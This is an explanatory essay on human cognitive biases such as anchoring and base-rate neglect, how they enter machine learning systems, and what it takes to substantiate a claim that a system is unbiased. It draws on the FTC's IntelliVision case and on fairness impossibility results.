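# Human cognitive biases and the claim that a machine learning system is unbiased

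## What a cognitive bias is and how it can reach a machine learning system

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or accuracy. Psychologists and behavioural economists have named well over a hundred since the early 1970s, and they still argue about how many are real. A machine learning system includes a trained model and the data, settings and people through which the model produces decisions or answers. Cognitive biases matter to such a system because those people bring their habits of judgement to it.

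The definition of a cognitive bias has to state a standard, because a judgment can only be biased relative to one. Someone who has watched a roulette wheel land on red six times and now thinks black is due departs from probability theory, since earlier spins don't affect the next one. A preference for tea over coffee isn't a bias in this sense, because there is no standard for it to depart from. The definition also needs the word "systematic", because people make many errors that lean in no particular direction.

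### Bias and noise

Suppose that five people estimate the length of a journey that takes 100 minutes. They answer 88, 109, 97, 112 and 94. Some answers are too low and others too high, and they average 100. Another five people answer 108, 112, 109, 111 and 110. These answers are much closer together, but all of them are too high, and they average 110. The first group's answers show noise, which is scatter with no consistent direction. The second group's answers show a bias of 10 minutes, which is their average error.

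The mean of the squared errors, a common measure of total error, equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the mean squared distance of the answers from their own average). That gives 0 + 82.8 = 82.8 for the first group and 100 + 2 = 102 for the second, so the second group is less accurate even though its members agree more closely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrated the difference with teams at a shooting range in their book *Noise*, excerpted in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A noisy team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, while a biased team's shots are systematically off target.

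Averaging cures noise and leaves bias alone. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draw the line in the same place: random error may distort a result on any one occasion but balances out on average, and systematic error does not. A thousand more people who judge like the second group would still put the journey at about 110 minutes. (Five answers are few, of course. If each were equally likely to fall high or low, all five would come out high once in 32 tries, so a careful reader would want more of them before calling the group biased.)

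### The experiments of Tversky and Kahneman

The research programme began in 1969, when Kahneman invited a fellow psychologist, Amos Tversky, to speak at his seminar. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled that a conversation about errors of judgement started right after the seminar and turned into a collaboration of more than 13 years. Their best-known early paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, published in *Science* in 1974, argued that people use heuristics to answer hard questions about probability and quantity. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one, and it is often, but not always, accurate.

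"Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" compares mental shortcuts to the way people judge distance by eye. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, which works fairly well because more distant objects do look less sharp. But relying on sharpness also leads to predictable errors, as people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days.

One shortcut of this kind is to judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by giving people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asking how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. These proportions are base rates, which measure how common an outcome is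 in a group before anything is known about the individual case. By the rules of probability, the odds that a person was an engineer should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition, but the two sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. One sketch, of a capable and well-liked married man of 30 named Dick, contained nothing that bore on his profession, and people put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 per cent under both conditions. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but ignored them when given even this uninformative one.

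The paper's most famous experiment tested anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. The experimenters spun a seemingly random wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, in front of the participants. They had rigged it to stop only at 10 or 65, according to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*; the 1974 paper omits this detail. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

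We can see the bias here without knowing the true share of African countries in the United Nations. A number from a wheel carries no information about that share, so it should have made no difference to the estimates, but it made a difference of 20 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but not far enough. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512, presumably because their first few multiplications had given them a smaller number to start from. The correct answer is 40,320.

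Half a century later, anchoring is still well supported, though the wheel is a weaker example of it than its fame suggests. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), covers 2,601 measured effects with an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review of replications on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern. Anchoring on factual estimates held up in a project with some 5,000 participants, but two experiments in which researchers rolled dice in plain view and then asked people to price goods found no effect. The safer conclusion is that numbers influence people when they seem relevant to the question. Most of the numbers that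 people see while building a machine learning system, such as last year's figure or a model's suggested score, do seem relevant.

### How people build a system

Suppose a website operator wants software to catch abusive comments. The operator must first choose a target, which is what the model will predict. No instrument measures abuse, so the operator uses a stand-in, perhaps "a comment that our reviewers would remove". The operator then collects, say, 50,000 old comments from the site, and people called raters mark each one as abusive or acceptable. Each mark is a label, the answer that goes with a training example. Not all labels are opinions. A bank that wants to predict default, for example, can look up who repaid. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs match the labels more closely. The operator tests the result on labelled comments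 that were not used in training and, if satisfied, puts the model to use. Moderators look at the comments it flags and decide what to remove.

A language model, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, goes through the same stages, but their relative importance differs. Developers first train it to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, which supplies the answers. They then refine it in a stage called post-training. Efforts to improve these models increasingly focus on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. In one common form of post-training, people, whom this report also calls raters, read two answers to the same question and say which is better, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer.

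The journey times show how a bias gets from people into a model. Suppose a model must learn the length of that journey as a single number from the estimates alone. If training minimises the mean squared error, the model learns the average of the estimates. It learns the correct value, 100, from the noisy group, because their errors cancel out, but it learns 110 from the biased group. If the developers then test the model trained on the biased group against fresh estimates from people with the same bias, its average error is about zero, so the test does not reveal the bias.

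### The basic error rates

Tests of a system like the comment filter usually rely on a few counts. If 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, the base rate is 10 per cent.

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Filter lets it pass | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the system misses, here 20 of the 100 abusive comments, or 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it wrongly flags, here 90 of the 900 acceptable comments, or 10 per cent. The predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 of 170, or 47 per cent, so more than half of the flagged comments are acceptable. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is not very informative here, because a filter that never flagged anything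 would get 900 comments right, 10 more than this one.

On a politer site, where only 20 comments in 1,000 are abusive, the same filter with the same two error rates catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Its predictive value drops to 16 out of 114, or 14 per cent. A moderator who judges each flag by how abusive the comment looks, and forgets how rare abuse is on the site, makes the same mistake as the people who read about Dick.

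All these rates are calculated as if the column headings "abusive" and "acceptable" were facts, but in practice they are usually a rater's judgments.

### Where human judgement enters

Schwartz and colleagues observe that design teams bring their individual and collective cognitive biases into the process, and that these can affect assumptions such as whether the job needs AI. Bias can enter at four main points.

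- **Target and data:** whoever chooses what to predict, and from which records, may settle on what comes easily to mind or to hand.
- **Labels and ratings:** raters who share a bias pass it to the model as if it were the right answer.
- **Tests:** testers decide which cases to try and when to stop looking, and they may look hardest where they expect good news.
- **Use of the output:** the people who act on a prediction may misread it, or defer to it against other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

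A system can also be skewed without any error in human thinking. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish human bias from systemic and statistical bias. Systemic bias arises when an institution's ordinary rules and norms favour some groups over others, and statistical bias arises when a sample does not represent the population. Looking only for cognitive biases will therefore miss part of what people mean when they call a system biased.

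People who judge the claim that a system is unbiased are open to the same errors, and expertise only partly protects them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes a survey that Tversky conducted at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents greatly overestimated the chance that a result would replicate in a small sample. Experts like these could easily make too much of a clean result on a few dozen test cases. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training avoid elementary mistakes, such as believing that black is due after a run of red, but make the same kinds of error on less obvious problems.

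The claim that a machine learning system is unbiased holds only if the target, the data, the labels and the tests were all sound, and people overestimate the chance that several conditions will all be met. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which had a 48 per cent chance of success, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red.

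Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of a bias does not ensure control over it, and Kahneman remarks that other people's mistakes are much easier to recognise than one's own. A written tally can help with one error, overconfidence, by recording how many of the claims that a reviewer was 90 per cent sure of proved true. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people do not naturally group their past judgements by how confident they were, so without a tally, a reviewer who is right about only half of those claims may never find out.

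## Establishing what the word "unbiased" is claimed to mean

From late 2018 to early 2024, the Californian company IntelliVision advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". Its parent company built the software into home security systems and touch panels, which people unlock by scanning a registered face. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision of making claims it could not support. The company had never explained what it meant by "bias", an omission that one commissioner considered decisive.

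### The case against IntelliVision

The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that IntelliVision exaggerated the software's accuracy and the size of its training set. The company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but at least 100 algorithms did better than IntelliVision's when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate proof that a photo or video could not fool the software, and that its claims about bias were false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

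Because the FTC called the claim "unsubstantiated", it only had to show that IntelliVision had no testing to support it, not that the software was biased. The FTC also had some evidence of bias, since NIST's results showed that the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth.

In a face recognition lock on a front door, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative locks the owner out. NIST has found that many companies' algorithms produce more false positives for women than for men, and more for East Asian, American Indian, and West and East African faces than for Eastern European ones. A lock with that flaw protects some households less well than others, even if it never locks an owner out.

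IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and in January 2025 the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which runs for 20 years, bars the company from claiming any "lack of bias" in its face recognition unless it has "competent and reliable testing." Qualified people must run the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record how many people the test pictures show, where the pictures came from and anything that contradicts the results. Each violation could cost it up to $51,744. The order's list of definitions doesn't include "bias."

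Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, supported the complaint but did not want his vote to fix the meaning of the word. Ferguson (2024) called the question of what it means "open to philosophical and political dispute" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Unequal error rates are one possible definition of bias. Other definitions might depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how diligently they tried to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects the reality that the system is supposed to capture. IntelliVision could have stated which definition it meant. Ferguson argued that because it did not, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim. A reasonable consumer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean that false positive and false negative rates were equal across genders and races, which was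 not true of the software.

This argument rests on FTC policy from 1984, which makes a seller liable when a claim has several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false. A concurrence gives one commissioner's reasons and doesn't bind anyone later. Still, it offers a sound working rule for people who check such claims. They don't have to settle what bias is; they need only list what a reasonable reader might take "unbiased" to mean and ask for evidence on each reading.

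At least five readings bear on machine learning, and they call for different evidence. (The developer of a chatbot might also mean that its answers are politically neutral, or free of the errors of judgement that people make. Those claims need tests of their own.)

### Statistical bias

Statistical bias is the average error that the journey times illustrated. Formally, it is an estimate's expected value minus the true value. The expected value is the average that a method would give if someone could repeat it many times with fresh data.

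Checking for statistical bias requires a set of cases with true values from an independent source. The checker subtracts the true value from each estimate and averages the differences, keeping their signs. The average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by 6 minutes in the country and underestimates them by 6 minutes in town. If half the deliveries go to each, its bias is zero even though every estimate is wrong by 6 minutes. Anyone who claims zero statistical bias therefore has to state which cases the average covers, and whether the bias is also zero for town and country separately.

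Zero bias does not guarantee accuracy either. If the true value is 10 and an unbiased method produces estimates with a variance of 25, its mean squared error is 25. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 lowers the average to 8, a bias of −2, but it also lowers the variance to 0.8² × 25 = 16. The mean squared error is then 4 + 16 = 20, so the biased method is more accurate.

Developers deliberately add bias to reduce variance. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025), a review of what "bias" means in AI, lists several common techniques that do this, including discarding outliers and stopping training early. It also warns that the benefit depends on choosing the right bias. If the true value were 100, multiplying the estimate by 0.8 would produce a bias of −20 and a mean squared error of 416.

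### Inductive bias

A trained model has to give answers about cases outside its training examples, and those examples don't determine the answers. The assumptions that let a learner go beyond its examples are its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that every learner needs one. He defined "bias" as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than consistency with the training examples.

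Mitchell's argument is easy to check on a small case. Suppose a comment filter records whether a comment contains a swear word, whether it is in capitals and whether it names another user. These three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of comment. A rule labels each kind abusive or acceptable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Raters now label five of the eight kinds. They accept comments that have none of the features or only one, and they reject comments that swear and name a user but are not in capitals. The other three kinds have no labels, so 2³ = 8 rules fit all five labels.

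| Rule | Capitals and a name | Swearing and capitals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 2 | acceptable | acceptable | abusive |
| 3 | acceptable | abusive | acceptable |
| 4 | acceptable | abusive | abusive |
| 5 | abusive | acceptable | acceptable |
| 6 | abusive | acceptable | abusive |
| 7 | abusive | abusive | acceptable |
| 8 | abusive | abusive | abusive |

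In every column, four rules give "abusive" and four give "acceptable". A learner that has only the labels therefore has no reason to prefer either answer for any unseen comment. More labels don't break the tie. If the raters label a sixth kind, four rules still fit the labels, and they split two to two on each of the remaining kinds.

To predict anything, the learner must favour some rules over others. It will pick Rule 8 if it assumes that any two warning signs make a comment abusive, and Rule 2 if it assumes that abuse requires both a swear word and a target. Both rules fit the labels perfectly, but they predict different labels for two of the three unseen kinds of comment.

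Mitchell named some reasonable grounds for such preferences, including knowledge of the subject and the simplicity of a rule. But an inductive bias can be a bad one. Whatever the truth about the three unseen kinds, exactly one of the eight rules gets all of them wrong. Waters and Honenberger point out that a learner that picked such a rule would arguably do no better than one that made no predictions.

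A developer's claim that a system has no bias of any kind is therefore false, because every working system has inductive bias. A checker can reasonably ask which assumptions the developer built in and how much the results change under other plausible ones. Ferguson's rule would not have required IntelliVision to account for its inductive bias, since hardly any buyer of a home security system would read the slogan that way. In technical documents, though, "bias" often means inductive bias, and a reader who takes it for an admission of prejudice will be wrong.

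### Differences between groups

Phrases such as "racial bias" and "gender bias" almost always refer to unfair treatment. Researchers usually look for it by calculating the same statistic for each group and comparing the results. They have proposed dozens of such measures, and most disputes involve one of four.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people whom the system flags or selects |
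| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Predictive parity | The predictive value |
| Calibration | How often the outcome occurs among people with the same score |

Each measure uses different counts. A checker needs only the system's decisions to test for demographic parity, but the other three measures also require the true outcomes. Those outcomes may not be known for years, or may depend on somebody's judgement.

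The four-fifths rule in US employment law gives a rough threshold for demographic parity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a protected group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. If a hiring system invites 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women to an interview, the ratio is 70 per cent and the system fails the test. Individual fairness compares people instead of groups and requires similar predictions for similar individuals, but it is difficult to decide who counts as similar.

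The appropriate measure depends on what the system does. Waters and Honenberger suggest demographic parity for something like emergency payments to all citizens, and equal error rates for decisions such as loans or release before trial, where a mistake can be very damaging. They think predictive parity may suit advertising because mistakes there do little harm, but this seems to underestimate the harm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, raise the possibility that a platform shows women advertisements for lower-paid jobs, and women who never see the better-paid jobs lose the chance to apply for them.

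### Intent and diligence

Calling a company's software "unbiased" can also mean that its developers did not set out to disadvantage any group. The evidence for this would be in design documents, messages and the reasons people gave for their choices at the time. Test results cannot show whether it is true, because well-meaning developers can produce a system with very unequal error rates, and developers who want to disadvantage a group can fail to do so. The FTC, for example, did not accuse IntelliVision of wanting its software to work less well for women.

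The developers' diligence, another item on Ferguson's list, is easier to examine. A checker can ask whether the developers looked for disparities during training, what they found and what they did about it. But a buyer who reads "zero bias" expects an unbiased system, and developers can be diligent without producing one.

Ferguson also allowed that a disparity might reflect the reality that a system measures, or limits on what anyone can learn about that reality at a sensible cost. The first defence is strong in some settings. A medical model, for example, should find more prostate cancer in men than in women. The defence is much weaker in face recognition, because the task is only to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the right answer doesn't depend on sex or race. A developer could still argue that some faces are harder to tell apart in the available pictures, but that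 is a factual claim that also needs evidence.

### Departure from a symmetry standard

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly looks for what the many uses of the word have in common. He describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and argues that typical cases break a symmetry. Respecting a symmetry means treating like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. A referee who favours one team breaks the symmetry between the teams, and a biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. Because a biased coin is not at fault, Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a neutral one.

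Waters and Honenberger apply this account to AI and define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. Many such violations are harmless or necessary, since an accurate model has to reflect the asymmetries in the world. They propose three reasons for finding a bias unacceptable: it makes the system less accurate, it treats people unfairly, or it departs from a valid ideal of reasoning. They advise anyone who calls a system biased to specify which symmetry it violates and whether that is bad. This advice applies equally to anyone who calls a system unbiased.

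A checker can test for bias in this sense by changing something that should make no difference and seeing whether the output changes. For example, they might send a hiring system the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores. The test covers only the difference the checker chose. A system that ignores names may still mark down a career break, and people can disagree about whether two applicants who differ in that respect are "like cases".

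Philosophers dispute parts of the account. Berker, in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), argues against positing a neutral sense of the word at all. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. This dispute matters little to someone checking a claim, but another objection does matter. A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, whichever team has the ball. Kelly's general account counts him as biased because he departs from the rules systematically, but the reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent.

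Plenty of software is equally inaccurate for every group. A face recognition lock that shuts out one owner in five, regardless of sex or race, has equal false negative rates across those groups but works very badly as a lock. A buyer who takes "unbiased" to mean "accurate" is confusing two claims that need separate evidence.

### Why the group measures conflict

It is usually mathematically impossible for a seller to satisfy Ferguson's rule by meeting every group measure at once, because an equation connects the error rates, the predictive value and the base rate (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*).

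Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of truly positive people is pN, and the system catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. These people make up a share PPV, the predictive value, of everyone whom the system flags. For each of them there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it flags wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative, and N cancels out:

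FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives.

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who will default. Half of the applicants in group A would default, and a fifth of those in group B would. The model has a predictive value of 80 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent in both groups.

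| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The lender can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, even though a creditworthy applicant from group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

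The lender can remove that difference only by creating another. If it brings group A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent and keeps the predictive value at 80 per cent, the model can catch only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters, a false negative rate of 80 per cent. If it instead lets group B's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent and keeps both false negative rates at 20 per cent, the model will flag 160 people in group B who would repay and 160 who would not. Of the people flagged, 80 per cent in group A would default, compared with 50 per cent in group B.

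This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were broadly right. In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The equation shows that if predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

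Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score for truly negative people in both. If those two averages are x and y, a group with base rate p has an overall average score of px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this equal to p, so p(1 − x + y) = y. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy that equation only if 1 − x + y = 0 and y = 0, which makes x = 1. Every positive person then scores 1 and every negative person scores 0, so unless the base rates are equal, only perfect prediction meets all three conditions.

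This proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges and loan officers as much as to software. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the difficulty to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

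The result rules out equality on all these measures at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but it does not rule out equality on a measure that the seller has named. The lender could equalise both error rates if it gave up equal predictive values. The result therefore does not show, as people sometimes conclude, that every claim to be unbiased is false or that every failure to be unbiased is excusable. IntelliVision could not have used it as a defence either, because Ferguson held the company to equal rates of false positives and false negatives, which are mathematically possible together.

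Exact equality is also more than most people want. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used algebra and experiments on five real datasets, and found many possible models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even where base rates differed moderately.

A variant of the lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base rates of default are 50 per cent in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, and the model misses 40 per cent of defaulters in both. If its predictive value is 80 per cent in the first group and 75 per cent in the second, the false positive rates are 15 and about 13 per cent. Each of the three measures then differs between the groups by no more than 5 percentage points. If the second group's base rate were 20 per cent and everything else stayed the same, its false positive rate would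 be 5 per cent, 10 points below the first group's.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues' finding is consistent with this, because a margin of 5 points is a loose standard for "nearly". Whether that margin is acceptable is a separate question, since 5 points is 50,000 people among a million applicants who would repay.

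A seller can't get around the problem by passing a longer list of tests, either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can meet every criterion on a finite list and still violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. This doesn't show that every system treats someone badly, because their theorem counts a very wide range of statistical comparisons as criteria, including many that nobody would think of as fairness. But it does mean that passing a set of tests supports only a claim about those tests, not the unqualified claim that a system is "unbiased".

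### Rewriting the slogan

IntelliVision promised zero gender or racial bias on its website "through model training with millions of faces". Even if the company had trained the software on millions of faces, a buyer would still have needed to know how it performed, because nearly all of those faces could have belonged to one group.

A testable version has to name the task, the measure, the groups, the permitted difference and the evidence. With invented figures, it might read:

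> When version 4 of the software, at its factory setting, checks whether a face belongs to a registered user, it sometimes accepts a stranger or rejects a user by mistake. The rate of each error differs by no more than a factor of 1.5 between women and men, and between people born in any two of six listed regions. An outside laboratory measured these rates in March 2024, using pictures of 20,000 people who did not appear in the training data. The full results, including the rates for each group, are on our website.

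With this claim, the company commits only to equal error rates, within a stated margin, between the groups the laboratory compared. The claim doesn't cover the developers' intentions or other groups, such as older and younger people. It also names region of birth where the slogan said "racial", so a buyer who cares about race can see that the evidence is indirect.

The margin is a ratio because false positives in face recognition are rare. Suppose the software wrongly accepted 1 stranger in 10,000 for men and 1 in 200 for women. The rates would differ by less than half a percentage point, so a company that allowed a margin of one point could report success even though the women's locks would be 50 times as likely to open for the wrong person.

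A claim that a system is unbiased should also state the source of the test data, because the data alone can produce equal results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

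Unlike the slogan, the longer claim could be shown to be false to everyone's satisfaction. Another laboratory might test the same version and find that it accepted 3 in 10,000 strangers for men and 6 in 10,000 for women. The factor would then be 2, and if the test was large enough to rule out chance, the company would have to withdraw the claim.

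## Choosing the biases that matter from a long catalogue

Even a claim that specifies its task, measure, groups and margin can rest on bad evidence, because people can make errors when they choose the data, label it and run the tests. Anyone checking the claim has to choose which human errors to look for, because looking for all of them is impractical. One widely used catalogue lists 154 cognitive biases. Looking for each of them at all four points where human judgement enters a system would mean 616 checks. At an hour each, these would take more than 15 working weeks. Much of that time would be wasted, since many of the listed biases have little to do with building software and some may not be real.

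### What the catalogue contains

The figure of 154 comes from *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*, which Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018) wrote to help people who design charts and other displays of data. They started from Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, which had 176 entries in November 2017, because it was by far the longest they could find. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) puts the total at more than 180 and growing. Most academic classifications cover only 10 to 40 biases, usually the ones that matter in the authors' field.

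Earlier classifications mostly sorted biases by their supposed cause, such as the heuristic behind them. Psychologists disagree about the causes, so Dimara and colleagues sorted biases by the task participants were doing when experimenters observed the bias. They found six main tasks.

| Task | What participants do | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Judge a quantity or a probability | 33 | Planning fallacy: underestimating how long one's own work will take |
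| Decision | Choose between options | 33 | Status quo bias: avoiding options that require a change |
| Hypothesis assessment | Judge whether a statement is true | 11 | Confirmation bias: favouring evidence that fits an existing belief |
| Causal attribution | Explain events or behaviour | 12 | Self-serving bias: taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances |
| Recall | Remember or recognise something | 39 | Misinformation effect: later information changes the memory of an event |
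| Opinion reporting | State a belief on a political, moral or social issue | 21 | Bandwagon effect: moving one's stated opinion towards the majority's |

Five more entries fit none of the tasks. One is the ostrich effect, investors' tendency to check their portfolios less often when the news is bad.

Availability and the illusory truth effect will also matter later. Availability, in the estimation group, means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, people tend to think that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, apparently because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The illusory truth effect, in the hypothesis group, is the tendency to believe a statement after hearing it repeatedly.

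Dimara and colleagues also sort the biases into five kinds, which they call flavours. A bias may arise from a link between two pieces of information (association), a comparison with a starting point (baseline), reluctance to change the current state (inertia), how well something fits an expected or desired result (outcome), or a person's own point of view (self-perspective). They devised the flavours intuitively and regard them as less rigorous than the grouping by task.

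Grouping the biases by task is more useful to a checker, because the tasks match work that people do on a system. A team that sets a launch date is estimating, a team that picks a target is deciding, and a tester who asks whether the filter treats two dialects alike is assessing a hypothesis. Raters who judge whether a political comment is offensive are reporting opinions. Recall, the largest group, matters less. It includes the tendencies to remember humorous items better than serious ones and pictures better than words, which should have little effect on a team that keeps written records.

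### Why the count is unreliable

A bias stayed in the catalogue if at least one peer-reviewed paper reported an experiment on it or described someone else's experiment in detail. Dimara and colleagues stopped searching once they found such a paper, and they did not assess the experiment's design, statistics or effect size. An entry therefore shows that someone has reported the bias, but not whether others could replicate the result.

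The researchers dropped 21 entries because they could find no source for them. They also reported 13 duplicates and added three biases from the literature. Subtracting 21 and 13 from 176 leaves 142, but they counted 151 before the additions, so the two groups must overlap or some of the duplicates stayed in. They deliberately kept similar pairs if different papers had studied them under different names.

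Popular lists of biases include opposites, such as optimism bias and pessimism bias, or the tendencies to think oneself better than average and worse than average. Both biases in a pair can be real if they occur under different conditions. For example, people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But someone who ignores the conditions can explain any result afterwards, by attributing a team's forecast to optimism if it was too high and to pessimism if it was too low. A checker who suspects a bias should therefore write down its expected direction before looking at the data.

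### Proposals that reduce the list to a few causes

Many entries in the catalogue may be the same error under different names. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) propose that 17 biases come from six basic beliefs, combined with people's general tendency to process information in ways that fit their existing beliefs.

| Belief | Some biases that it might explain |
|---|---|
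| My experience is a reasonable reference | Overestimating how many people share one's opinions, or how much they notice one's appearance |
| I make correct assessments of the world | Bias blind spot: seeing bias in others more readily than in oneself |
| I am good | Self-serving bias |
| My group is a reasonable reference | Treating one's own group as typical of everyone |
| My group is good | Judging the same act more kindly when a member of one's own group did it |
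| People's attributes shape outcomes | Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out |

People tend to look for information that fits a belief, interpret unclear information as support for it, apply stricter standards to evidence against it and remember the supporting evidence better. They do this even when they have no stake in the answer, so a tester with no financial interest in a product can still test it badly.

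Oeberst and Imhoff distinguish biased processing of evidence from simply holding a strong belief. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer puts the odds that a comment filter treats two dialects equally at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three separate tests then give results that are each twice as likely if the filter treats the dialects unequally. Each result should halve the odds, from 4 to 2, then to 1, then to ½, which leaves a probability of 33 per cent. A colleague who started at 99 to 1 should still be about 93 per cent sure after the same tests. That colleague is hard to persuade but not biased. A third developer, who dismisses each result as a bad batch of comments and stays at 80 per cent, has processed the evidence in a biased way. A checker has to find out whether these people would have questioned the batches if the results had favoured the filter, because their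 final confidence doesn't show who is biased.

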